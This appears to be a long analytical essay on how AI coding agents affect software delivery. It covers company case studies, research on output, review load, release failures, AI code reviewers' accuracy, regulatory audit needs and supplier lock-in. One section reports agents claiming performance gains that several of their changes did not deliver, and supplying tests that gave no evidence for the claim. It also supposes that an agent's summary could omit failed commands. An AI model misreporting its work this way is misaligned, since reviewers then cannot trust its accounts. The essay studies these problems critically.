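The cause matters to any company hoping to copy the result. If Bugbot catches faults in new code, the benefit should last as long as Amplitude uses it, but if agents mainly worked through a backlog of old bugs, the benefit comes only once. Amplitude could find out by tracing each reported bug to the change that introduced it, then comparing changes made before and after the rebuild.

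### Stripe's unattended agents

Stripe's agents, called minions, work unsupervised. The essay's figure of more than 1,000 merged pull requests a week was out of date when Staples used it. InfoQ (2026) reported in March that the number had passed 1,300.

Stripe had less to rebuild than Amplitude. According to Stripe's *Minions*, its engineers already worked on remote machines that the company keeps warmed up so that one is ready within ten seconds. These machines have no access to customers' data or to production, so Stripe's agents, called minions, can run commands on them without asking permission. Stripe then wrote a program to direct the agents. Some steps, such as implementing the task, are left to the model, while others, such as running the linter, are ordinary code that runs the same way every time.

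Stripe also has more than three million tests that can check the minions' code. A minion gets at most two runs of the full CI pipeline. After the second, the work goes back to the person who asked for it, because Stripe thinks further attempts bring diminishing returns.

Stripe's weekly figure of 1,300 covers only merged changes that contain no human-written code. It leaves out abandoned attempts and changes that someone had to finish by hand. Stripe doesn't report how many of these there were, or how often the merged changes caused problems, so an outsider can't calculate its cost per accepted change. People also review all of the minions' work. If each review took 30 minutes, 1,300 reviews would take 650 hours a week, which is full-time work for about 16 people.

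### Spotify's maintenance changes

The essay attributes 1,500 pull requests to Spotify's agent, Honk. That was a running total as of November 2025, when Spotify published *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025). By March 2026, Honk was merging 1,000 every ten days, according to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), a report on a conference talk.

Honk does a lot of maintenance, such as moving hundreds of services to a new version of Java. It works inside Fleet Management, an older Spotify system that uses scripts to make the same change in many places. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that more than 2.5 million automated pull requests were merged through that system over several years, most of them without human review. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the publicity around Honk, puts the total for 2024 at 652,000. At 1,000 pull requests every ten days, Honk would merge about 36,500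 a year, less than 6% of the 2024 total.

Honk is still valuable, because it handles changes that were too complicated for scripts. A recent Java migration took three days, while earlier ones kept hundreds of teams busy for weeks or months. But counting pull requests can mislead, because a script that raises a version number in 1,000 programs adds as much to the total as 1,000 new features.

Spotify attributes much of its success to standardisation that began long before it had agents. Its server programs mostly use the same technology and similar designs, so agents have many consistent examples to follow. The company says agents do measurably worse in its more fragmented code.

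Developers across Spotify now open pull requests 76% more often. Anthropic (2026) advertised the same talk with a figure of 60%, which may be older. Spotify acknowledges that the increase also means 76% more to review. It is letting more safe changes merge automatically and thinks the bottleneck is moving to decisions about what to build.

Amplitude, Stripe and Spotify chose their own measures, and none reports results for similar teams that carried on as before. Companies with disappointing results are also less likely to publish them.

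Comparing developers within one company doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, reports that Uber's heaviest users of AI produce 52% more pull requests than its lighter users, but objects that Uber gave no information about quality. Another weakness is that the heavy users may have been more productive to begin with.

### A company that ordered twice the output

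*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has enough data to account for such differences. The paper studies an unnamed mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company set no limit on spending on AI tools.

The researchers collected records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Their main analysis uses the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, of whom 113 never used either of the company's two main AI tools. They compared each developer's output before and after the developer first used AI, then adjusted for the change in colleagues' output over the same months. For example, if one developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while colleagues went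 from 20 to 22, the estimated increase from AI would be 36% instead of 50%. This assumes that without AI, the developer's output would have changed at the same rate as the colleagues' output.

The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Output barely changed when the company announced the target. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more.

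It is less certain how much of the doubling came from AI. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46%. Two other methods put the increase at only about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers think those methods understate the effect because they treat a steep company-wide rise in early 2026 as an effect of the date, when AI probably caused much of it.

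The developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and very small ones became less common. Developers worked only about one extra day a month. The number of pull requests for new features grew faster than the total, and the number for bug fixes grew fastest. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones that AI had introduced.

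The gain was also larger in newer repositories. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in those created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% rise could be due to chance. This fits Staples's expectation that old systems will stay under human control for longer, although the newer repositories also used more modern technology.

In the study, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level. That works out at roughly $19 per pull request in April, up from less than $2. Each additional pull request came with about $45 more in spending. This is still cheap compared with an engineer's time, but a company can't assume that generating code will keep getting cheaper if its developers respond by using much more AI.

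### What happened to review

Over the same period, the company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The table gives approximate figures, based on the percentages that He and colleagues report and scaled so that the company starts with 100 pull requests.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and left a comment | 39 | 65 |
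| A person approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. AI reviewers checked many of those, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

In the queue examples earlier, unreviewed changes piled up until the team added reviewers. At this company, after the mandate, a pull request labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to merge, counting from the first human review, than a similar one by the same author in the same month. But the company avoided a much longer queue by asking people to review a smaller share of the work. Its chosen measure, merged pull requests, counted the extra output but did not reflect the drop in the share that people reviewed.

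Quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow up with a bug fix than with a new feature.

Reverts are a crude measure of quality, though. When an agent can repair a fault in ten minutes, a developer may fix the faulty change instead of reverting it, so the fault is never counted. The rapid growth in bug fixes is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. The count also leaves out faults that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to change later. And even if the share of changes that are reverted stays the same, more changes mean more failures. The number of reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times, so customers could be encountering more faults even though each change is no riskier than before.

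Given these results, many of the missing reviews may have been unnecessary, or the company may have taken on a risk that hasn't yet caused visible harm. Records of production incidents would help distinguish the two possibilities, but the study has none.

### From lines of code to releases

Merging a change doesn't mean anyone will use it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work beyond merging to published releases and downloads. They combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who was similarly active on the same date a year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many apparent non-users in the adoption year could have been using AI privately.

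The table shows how much more output developers produced 21 to 30 weeks after adopting a tool. A commit is a set of changes that a developer saves together with a short description.

| Output | Tools that suggest code | Agents that work alongside a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
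| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

In the paper's headline result, the tools raise commits by 180% and releases by 30%. Only the commit figure includes work by agents that run unattended, because the researchers couldn't isolate those agents' contribution to releases. Without those agents, commits rise by about 140%, still far more than releases.

The evidence on releases is also thinner than the evidence on commits. To calculate a percentage change, the researchers needed developers who had released something in the 11 weeks before they adopted the tool, and most had not. They could include about 17,300 Claude Code adopters for commits but only 2,800 for releases. Those 2,800 developers made 29% more releases. Developers who adopted OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's agent for code editors showed no clear increase. The groups may differ in skill or kind of work, so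 this isn't good evidence that one tool is better.

Counting releases can also hide real progress. A project with monthly releases makes twelve a year, however much work its developers put into each one. A web company that updates its site whenever a change merges may never publish a numbered release. The study also covers only public repositories, so the 30% figure can't be applied directly to a company like Amplitude.

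Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a mathematical model. At each step, developers combine the output of the previous step with other work, such as review and design decisions. The model has two main numbers. The first, 0.75, is the weight of the earlier output. The second is an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, which is low and means that extra code is a poor substitute for the other work. If output at one step grows by a factor of *g* and the amount of other work stays the same, output at the next step grows by a factor of:

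(0.75/*g*³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Code-suggestion tools multiplied the number of lines of code by 3.28. For that increase, the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files, and the researchers measured 1.51. Putting 1.54 back into the formula as *g* gives 1.30 for commits. Repeating this step three more times gives 1.09 for releases, close to the measured 1.10.

If a tool could write an unlimited number of lines, the first term in the formula would disappear and the number of files would grow by a factor of 1.59, but releases would still grow by a factor of only 1.09. In this model, once a developer writes three times as much code, writing even more adds almost nothing to the number of releases.

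For agents, the same calculation predicts about 9% more releases from a 741% increase in lines, but the measured increase was 20%. This is probably because agents also help with later steps, such as running tests and preparing pull requests. If so, better agents could further narrow the gap between growth in code and growth in releases. Among people who adopted Claude Code soon after its launch, the effect on commits rose sharply when Anthropic released a stronger model in November 2025.

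The model is less useful for finding the cause of the gap. The researchers fitted its two parameters to five measurements, and they describe it as highly stylised. It also treats everything that isn't code from the previous step as "other work", which could equally be a reviewer's time or the time someone needs to think of a feature worth building.

### More apps for the same audience

Demirer and colleagues also looked at software released to the public. New iPhone and iPad apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser more than doubled from their 2023 level, to about 13,000 a month. New apps on Google Play, the Android app store, recovered from about 42,000 a month to 60,000 after a long decline.

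Total use of new apps didn't rise with the number released. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months and found no increase in any of the three stores. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

They conclude that the additional apps mostly fail to reach users. That is probably true, but the falling share of successful apps overstates the problem. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, a third more apps would still reach that level. Users might be spreading the same amount of attention over more apps, which could serve some of them better.

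The researchers can't tell whether the new apps are worse or just harder to find. App stores are also a poor guide to business software. A stock-checking tool that an agent writes for the online shop's twelve warehouse workers could save hours every week without receiving a public rating.

### Faster delivery and more failures

DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, studies whether teams' software works once they release it. For its *2025年AI辅助软件开发状况报告* (2025), DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025, and 90% of them used AI at work. Harvey (2025) writes in *DORA 2025* that AI improves throughput, the rate at which teams deliver changes, but often makes delivery less stable, meaning that more releases fail or need urgent repairs.

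DORA had previously linked AI to slower delivery. TechTarget reports that this link had disappeared by 2025, but the link with instability remained. Harvey told TechTarget he wasn't surprised, because companies feel constant pressure to go faster and stability comes second. DORA's survey can't show that AI caused the instability, since teams that adopt AI quickly may take more risks generally. It also took place before the company in He and colleagues' study saw its steepest rise in AI-written pull requests.

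*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a personal blog post, gives more alarming figures. It cites a DORA report on the financial return from AI for a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. Both figures could apply to the same teams only if those teams cut their pull requests by more than half, which would contradict the faster delivery that the post also reports. The figures probably come from different samples, and it would be unwise to rely on either without the original data.

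The post also cites a much smaller change, a rise from 5% to 6% in the share of releases that fail. Even that would matter at higher volume, because a team that went from 100 releases to 200 would go from five failures to twelve.

One team's experience shows how hard failure rates are to interpret. *20 months on a platform for real-time quality analysis of video streams* (2026) describes a team whose median review time rose from 5.3 hours to 22.8 during its first five months with an AI tool. The team recovered after it gave its AI reviewer project-specific rules. It then delivered faster, but its failure rate roughly doubled, from 8% to 17%, and the author concludes that quality didn't keep up.

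But the team had also gone from two pull requests per release to ten. If the failure rate counts releases, and each pull request has the same independent chance of breaking one, a chance of about 4% per pull request means that a release of two fails 8% of the time and a release of ten fails 34% of the time. The actual rate of 17% corresponds to a chance of less than 2% per pull request. On these assumptions, each change had become safer, and releases failed more often because they were bigger. Smaller releases might have helped more than stricter review.

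The gains are also very uneven between teams. daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* summarises data from more than 28 million pipeline runs at CircleCI, which sells CI pipelines. Average throughput rose 59% in a year, but most of the increase came from the top 5% of teams. The CircleCI figures cited earlier showed that the median team was doing more work on separate branches and less on the main branch. Amplitude, Stripe and Spotify may well resemble the top 5%, in which case their results are a poor guide to the median team's. CircleCI has an interest in persuading companies that their pipelines hold them back, but less reason to exaggerate how few of them have benefited.

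### A shortage of trust, ideas or demand

Staples would attribute the gap between code and releases to the effort of establishing that code can be trusted. The same gap would appear if companies ran out of good ideas, or if customers didn't want more software. A company could tell these explanations apart by looking at where its work gets stuck. Suppose the online shop's agents write five times as many changes as its developers used to, but customers hardly notice a difference.

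| Explanation | What the shop would find | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Too little capacity for checking | Finished changes waiting for tests or reviewers | A faster pipeline or more reviewers |
| Too few good ideas | Reviewers with time to spare, and new features that the shop soon removes | More research into what customers need |
| Too little demand | Features that work well but that few customers use | Writing less, or finding new customers |

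The strongest evidence that checking is in short supply comes from inside companies. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer's load doubled and AI-written changes took longer to merge. Amplitude found that review and validation slowed its work once agents had made coding faster.

Yet Amplitude and Spotify got past the problem fairly quickly by automating more of the checking. The changes merged, although that doesn't show whether the automated checks are accurate enough. The next bottleneck for both companies was deciding what to build. This fits the theory of constraints and what engineers who never saw coding as the main constraint would have predicted. If other companies follow the same path, the shortage of trust could be temporary and end sooner than Staples expects.

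The app stores provide better evidence for the other two explanations. Developers were confident enough to publish the new apps, so a queue for review can't have kept users away. Trust could still play a part if people tried the apps and found that they didn't work, but many of the apps attracted almost no users.

Demirer and colleagues' data could support a more direct test, which would compare public projects run by teams with those run by a single developer, who doesn't have to wait for a colleague's approval. If agents raise releases just as little in the single-developer projects, waiting for reviewers can't be the main reason for the gap. The difficulty of checking code could still be a reason, because a single developer has to check it alone.

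Companies could learn more from their own records. Besides the waiting times on Waydev's list, they would need to know who asked for each change, why it waited and whether anyone was using the result three months later. They would also need to link each incident to the change that caused it, since reverts and bug reports are incomplete.

An experiment would be more convincing. A company with many teams could give them all the same agents, then randomly assign some teams more reviewers and a faster pipeline, give others more time with customers, and leave the rest unchanged. If the first group delivered more features that people used, the company would have been short of checking capacity. If the second group did, it would have been short of good ideas, and if neither did, demand would be the likelier limit. The company would have to count features in use instead of pull requests, because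 the group with more reviewers would probably merge more changes whether or not anybody wanted them.

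## How much of the checking can be automated?

Amplitude and Spotify eased their shortage of reviewers by automating more of the checking. The shortage of trust that Staples describes will be temporary if machines can eventually check code as well and as cheaply as they write it. But it will last if some of the checking always needs a person, because agents can increase the amount of code much faster than companies can find people who understand it.

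GitLab's engineering department is trying to automate most of the checking, while Anthropic's playbook still requires a person to approve every merge and every production release. GitLab's aim is in tension with its chief executive's argument that trust is the new bottleneck, because if the engineers succeed, most of the human effort needed to establish trust will disappear.

### A returns rule that passes every test

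Suppose an issue for the online shop reads "accept returns for 30 days". An agent writes code that counts the days from the date of the order. It also writes tests in which a customer orders on 1 March and the shop accepts a return on 31 March but refuses one on 1 April. The tests all pass, and together they run every line of the new code.

The shop's terms give customers 30 days from delivery, but the new code counts from the order date. A customer who ordered on 1 March and received the parcel on 12 March has until 11 April, yet the code will reject a request made on 5 April. The tests pass because the agent based them on the same misreading as the code. Writing the tests first wouldn't have helped, because the agent would have written the same ones.

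A passing test shows that the software gives one expected result for one input, and someone had to choose both. Tests are therefore most useful when the people writing them don't share the agent's assumptions. If the customer service team had supplied five real cases with the right answers, one late delivery among them could have exposed the mistake. Older tests help for the same reason, but they only protect behaviour the shop already had.

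### Scans, proofs and staged releases

A static security scanner examines code without running it and looks for patterns that have caused trouble before, such as a customer's text going straight into a database command. It can check every line of every change within minutes. A clean result means none of the scanner's rules matched, and the returns code matches none of them because it isn't insecure. Scanners also flag many weaknesses that no attacker could use. GitLab's *Cut your vulnerability backlog with agentic remediation* (2026) describes agents that add information on how exploitable each finding is, so teams can start with the real risks.

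A formal proof can cover every possible input. An engineer or agent states a property mathematically and writes a proof that the code always has it, and a deterministic program called a proof checker verifies each step. This suits coding agents because nobody has to trust the agent that wrote the proof. The main obstacle used to be the effort of writing proofs. The team behind seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about 20 person-years proving that roughly 8,700 lines of code matched their specification, and finished in 2009. Agents that can write proofs should greatly reduce that effort.

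But an agent could also prove that the shop accepts a return exactly when no more than 30 days have passed since the order. The proof would be correct, but the customer would still lose the refund. Proofs work best where people can state what they want in a few lines, for example that no customer can read another customer's orders. They also depend on assumptions about everything outside the code. A proof that the shop sends each payment once doesn't guarantee that the bank will process it only once.

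A staged release tests the software on real customers, so it can expose mistakes that nobody thought to test for, but only if the team measures something the mistake would change. When the shop wrongly refuses a return, the software doesn't crash and the error rate stays normal. The first sign would be a complaint, at least a month after the first order under the new rule.

Rare faults also take a long time to appear. If a fault breaks one payment in a thousand, about 3,000 payments must go through the new version for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The shop takes about 600 payments a day. If a tenth of them, or 60 a day, went through the new version, that would take 50 days. A company with 10,000 times as many payments would need about seven minutes.

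Once someone notices a fault, the team needs to be able to undo the change quickly. Anthropic wants rollback to be a single command that the agent can run, and tells teams to practise it regularly in staging. Rolling back the returns code would stop further refusals, but the shop would still have to find the customers it had already turned away.

### Changes that pass the tests but wouldn't merge

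SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent writes a solution to each, and an automated grader tests it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written solutions, 265 of which had passed the grader's tests. Maintainers decide what enters a project's main code. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each solution.

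METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written solutions that pass the benchmark's tests. That figure adjusts for the maintainers' considerable inconsistency. When they reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%.

Some rejected solutions didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. If GitLab's engineering department is right that agents will read and edit most code, bad writing will matter less. The agents also had only one attempt, with no chance to respond to comments, and their models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do.

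In practice, maintainers have also been more selective about agents' work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares 1,059 pull requests from agents with 953 from people in five repositories in the first half of 2025. Maintainers merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the people's, though agents and people may have attempted different kinds of work.

Better tests can catch some of what maintainers catch. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) report in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* that a stricter set of tests called SWE-ABS rejects about 20% of the passing solutions from leading agents. But tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that developers often write the tests in a pull request to confirm one particular change. Such a test may reject a good alternative for, say, giving a function a different name.

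### How many defects AI reviewers find

Shen and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 90 changes that agents had written for Django, a toolkit for building websites. All 90 had passed the original tests, but the researchers judged 55 wrong and 35 correct after applying the stricter tests and rechecking every case. Three Claude models reviewed each change at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The models could read the repository and run their own tests but couldn't access the wider internet.

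| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted at low, medium and high effort | Correct changes rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67%, 47%, 45% | 6%, 6%, 6% | $0.04, $0.09, $0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65%, 60%, 49% | 6%, 9%, 9% | $0.02, $0.03, $0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78%, 64%, 51% | 6%, 20%, 11% | $0.002, $0.004, $0.008 |

AI review is cheap enough to use on every change. If agents submitted 600 changes to the shop and 100 were wrong, Opus at medium effort could review them all for $57. At the rates in the experiment, it would stop 53 of the wrong changes and 29 of the correct ones. The other 47 wrong changes would get through and make up 9% of those accepted, compared with 17% without a reviewer. That improvement is well worth $57, but the shop couldn't rely on AI review as its only check.

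Shen and Zhang work on Trust My Bot, a tool that uses AI to review code changes, so their conclusion that no setting was a strong gate goes against their commercial interest.

The true miss rate may be lower, because some of the 55 "wrong" changes might be acceptable. A model later reviewed them and judged that the issue clearly required the tested behaviour in only six. Opus at medium effort accepted one of those six, compared with 17 of the 32 where the issue didn't require it. Six cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, and no person has checked the model's judgements.

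Across all the settings, the reviewers accepted wrong changes 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews they described the defect but passed the change anyway. A company might catch more wrong changes by telling its reviewer which defects to block. Of the 27 false alarms, 18 concerned a real defect that is also in Django's official fix.

Opus had also memorized many of Django's official fixes during training. Where it could reproduce the whole fix, it accepted 64% of the wrong changes at medium effort, compared with 27% where it could reproduce only part. Shen and colleagues suggest that it may have compared changes with the memorized fix instead of with the issue. If so, AI reviewers might do better on a company's private code, which they haven't seen. But the fixes Opus memorized in full may belong to harder problems, which could also explain the difference.

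*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 pull requests from real projects, each of which had introduced a bug that someone later reported and fixed. The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini and revised their own reviews, found about a third of the bugs and nearly half of the most serious ones. These are older models, and they worked mainly from the changed lines. Unlike Shen and colleagues' reviewers, they could not run the code.

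Those bugs had all got past whatever review the project did, so finding a third of them would be a real improvement. The experiment can't show whether AI reviewers are better or worse than people overall, because it leaves out the bugs that people caught before merging.

Companies can misjudge an AI code reviewer if they go by how helpful its comments seem. About 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, were useful, but it found only 8% of the known bugs. Pereira and colleagues recommend testing a reviewer on known defects before using it, and using AI to assist human reviewers rather than to decide what merges. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) reports that existing AI reviewers also miss many defects when the evidence emerges gradually over several rounds of comments and revisions.

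### Whether a second model helps

None of these experiments tests whether a model reviews its own code more leniently. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research in which models favoured their own answers when grading open-ended text. This bias may not carry over to code, where a reviewer can run tests. A direct experiment would have two models each write code changes and then review both sets without being told which were their own.

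Anthropic recommends giving the final check to a fresh session, so that the assumptions behind the code don't influence the check. This would help if earlier reasoning had led the coding agent to a bad design, but it would help less with the returns rule, because a second copy of the model might well interpret "30 days" the same way.

Different models tend to miss the same faults. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong changes, and Haiku at high effort rejected 27. If their mistakes had been unrelated, about 13 wrong changes would have got past both, but 21 did. A second review by the same model may add even less. When Opus reviewed 20 of the changes again at high effort, it reached the same verdict every time. Models from different companies might make more varied mistakes, but someone would need to measure that before relying on it.

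### What agents report about their work

A reviewer with fifty changes to approve may rely heavily on the agent's descriptions of them. *Merged, Not Measured* tests one common claim, that a change makes software faster. Of 30 agent-written changes that were said to do this and that maintainers had merged, 18 made the software faster. Another nine made no significant difference or made it slower.

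In 17 of 28 changes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old code, so they provided no evidence for the claim that the new code was faster. This is natural for tests that check only results, because a faster program should give the same answers as before. A pipeline could detect such tests automatically by running each new test on the old code and flagging the ones that pass for the reviewer.

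An agent's summary can also leave out problems. Suppose the shop's agent couldn't open the terms of sale and wrote the returns rule from the issue alone. Its summary might not mention this, and the reviewer would miss the best clue that something was wrong. The shop could attach a list of every failed command to the pull request so that the reviewer wouldn't have to rely on the agent to report them.

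### How much companies automate now

Human involvement is still normal even at companies that build the models. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. "Steer" could mean anything from a short correction to close supervision, so the figure doesn't show how much human effort remains. It does suggest that most changes are still some way from needing no human involvement.

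In a survey of people who make decisions about software engineering, 40% reported using AI to generate code and 38% to review it. Fewer used it for testing (28%), CI pipelines and release automation (13%), security scanning (12%) or deployment decisions (6%). Some of the low figures may be sensible, since a pipeline can run tests without a language model. Only about 6% reported fully autonomous development.

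### Why GitLab is publishing more vulnerabilities

Machines have become very good at finding security flaws, and companies are struggling to deal with them all. GitLab's *Securing the software factory at machine speed* (2026) reports that the company had published 317 CVEs, the public records of known vulnerabilities, by 18 September 2026. At that pace, the year's total would be about 440, compared with 181 in 2025 and 170 in 2024.

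Agents may be introducing more flaws, either because their code is worse or because there is more of it. But a CVE's date shows when someone disclosed a flaw, and the faulty code may be much older. GCVE (2026) lists a GitLab flaw that could let an outsider disrupt the service by uploading malicious files. It affects versions going back to 8.0, which came out in 2015, so today's coding agents can't have caused it.

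Another record from the same month, CIRCL's *CVE-2026-1725 (GCVE-0-2026-1725)* (2026), describes a similar flaw that first appeared in a recent release, version 18.9, and that GitLab fixed in 18.9.1. Even so, a person may have written the code. GitLab could get a better idea of what caused the rise by sorting all 317 records by the first version affected. If most of the flaws go back many years, better searching is probably the main reason.

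People already appear to be searching harder for flaws. GitLab, which pays outsiders to report them, received just over 3,600 reports in 90 days, about ten times the daily rate in 2024. In October, AI models found two serious flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, that people had dismissed in 2012 as impossible to exploit. Since flaws like these can survive for a decade, human review never made code as trustworthy as it seemed.

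Someone still has to check which reports are real. At half an hour each, 40 reports a day would take 20 hours of staff time. GitLab uses agents to dismiss false alarms, write fixes and retest them, but each fix then needs the same approvals as any other change. Getting better at finding flaws can therefore add to the shortage of trust for a while, even when it makes the software safer in the end.

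### What auditors need to see

A company in a regulated industry has to show that its software works and that it followed the required process. The online shop takes card payments, so it must follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. For each change to the systems involved, the shop must record the reason, the effect on security, the approval and evidence of testing, and have a way to return to a secure state. The standard allows automated code review, but if the shop relies on people to review code, the reviewer can't be the author, and management must approve the result before release.

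Coding agents make it less obvious who the author is. If a developer asks an agent for a change and then approves it, the agent wrote the code, but no second person has looked at it. Anthropic's rule that an agent can't approve its own work doesn't cover this case, so a company should also stop the person who started the agent from being the only approver. Waydev reports that an engineering leader at Airbus asked what will replace "git blame", a command that shows who last changed each line, when agents submit most of the changes.

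Aviation has much stricter rules. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For the most critical software, someone other than the author must do much of the verification. If a tool replaces part of that work and nobody checks its output, the developer may first have to qualify the tool by showing that it does the job reliably. A developer would have difficulty doing this for an AI reviewer that accepts nearly half of the wrong changes it is given.

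It would be harder still if the supplier kept updating the reviewer. Anthropic's sample settings for regulated companies include a minimum version, which stops Claude Code from running in any version older than one the customer has assessed. But a newer version could still run before anyone had assessed it, and the minimum version setting doesn't fix which model does the reviewing.

The records need protection as well. GitLab's *Secure software factory* advises companies to show that the software they released is the version that passed the checks. It also warns that an audit record is less useful if the person or agent it monitors can change it. In eSecurityPlanet's *GitLab Patches Critical CVE-2026-19478 GraphQL Vulnerability*, a security researcher describes a flaw in GitLab that let attackers forge merge records with a single request and no password. GitLab had already patched its hosted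 service, but companies that ran their own installations were at risk until they updated. A company that copied each approval to a separate system as it happened could at least spot a forged one.

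## Who should own the controls and the accumulated knowledge?

Staples argues in GitLab's essay that an organisation should own its agents, whichever company supplies the model or the cloud, because he expects them to contain more and more of its expertise and working methods. He says the same of context, policies, records and evaluations, all of which GitLab wants to be portable so that companies can keep them when they change suppliers. For example, a company that keeps its own copy of every approval can still produce it after a change.

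Legal ownership of its review history doesn't guarantee that the online shop can keep using it. If only the supplier's software can interpret that history, the shop loses the use of it when it stops paying.

The records become more valuable as they accumulate. Waydev describes how each agent's work adds to them, as a company learns which changes it accepted or rejected, where a person stepped in and what failed in production. In time the company can test new models on its own code instead of relying on public benchmarks. If the records are stored in the old agent's service, the company may lose them just when it needs them to choose a replacement.

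### Why companies might change models

AI companies release new models often, and a customer may want a different one for each kind of work. GitLab's *10 questions to ask any software vendor about sovereignty* (2026) therefore advises customers not to let a supplier lock them into one model.

Few companies would switch models with every release, since a small improvement may not matter for their work, but price can be a better reason to switch. In October, GitLab reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), had completed as many tasks as Claude Opus 5 at about a fifth of the cost. Two other open-weight models matched Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5 at a third and an eighth of the cost. The company that He and colleagues studied spent $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, and cutting that by four-fifths would save nearly $700. But GitLab ran the benchmark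 with its own agents and sells access to GLM 5.3, so a company should repeat the comparison on its own tasks first.

In the survey that GitLab (2026) reported, 54% of organisations already used three or more AI coding tools. This is a stronger reason for independent controls than the pace of new releases, because these companies need rules that cover several agents today, even if they never replace one. But the figures don't show how heavily organisations used each tool, and a company with one main agent and a small trial of another has less need of a neutral layer.

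### The case for a single supplier

A lab can fit controls to its own agent more closely than an outside supplier can. Anthropic can design Claude, its permission prompts and its hooks together, and test the combination before each release. An outside supplier can control only what each agent allows. This limit affects the insurer's staging rule, because the version of Codex documented in May couldn't pause an action to ask a person.

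Using one supplier is also simpler. The customer has one contract, one log format and one support team. With two suppliers, each can blame the other when an agent ignores a rule, and the customer has to work out who is right.

GitLab uses much the same argument to sell its own platform. GitLab's chief technology officer says in Computer Weekly's *GitLab CTO on freeing developers for innovation with AI* that because the AI tools are built in, customers can apply policies without losing context, and their data doesn't have to leave the platform. GitLab also quotes the research firm Forrester, which recommends GitLab to enterprises "focusing on consolidation". So GitLab wants customers to stay free to choose their models but move most of their other development tools onto its platform. This position is consistent if companies change models much more often than they change code hosts.

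Dubach, in *dont go monolithic the agent stack is stratifying*, objects to all-in-one platforms. A company that buys one can upgrade only as fast as the platform's slowest part, and depends on the supplier's technical bets and priorities. Dubach compares these buyers to companies that committed to a single cloud supplier in 2015 and then spent years moving away. The objection applies to both Anthropic and GitLab.

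### Building the layer in-house

If agents have made code easy to produce, a company could have them write the layer too. Manu Narayan, GitLab's chief information officer, doubts this would be easy. He says in Computer Weekly's *GitLab CIO rejects ‘tokenmaxxing’ as it rebuilds work around agentic AI* that a company can easily get 90% of the way to an in-house application, but that the last 10%, which includes access controls and logs that nobody can alter, is "incredibly complex to build".

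Narayan was talking about business software in general, and his employer sells the alternative. But his point follows from Staples's argument. The shop's agents might write an audit log in an afternoon, but the shop would still find it hard to convince an auditor that no agent or employee could change the log.

Stripe and Spotify built the software that directs their agents, but both have large engineering teams and had spent years on the underlying systems. GitLab reported in June that even some AI labs had kept their existing Git providers, the companies that host their code, and built their own systems around them because so many agents copying whole repositories created a bottleneck.

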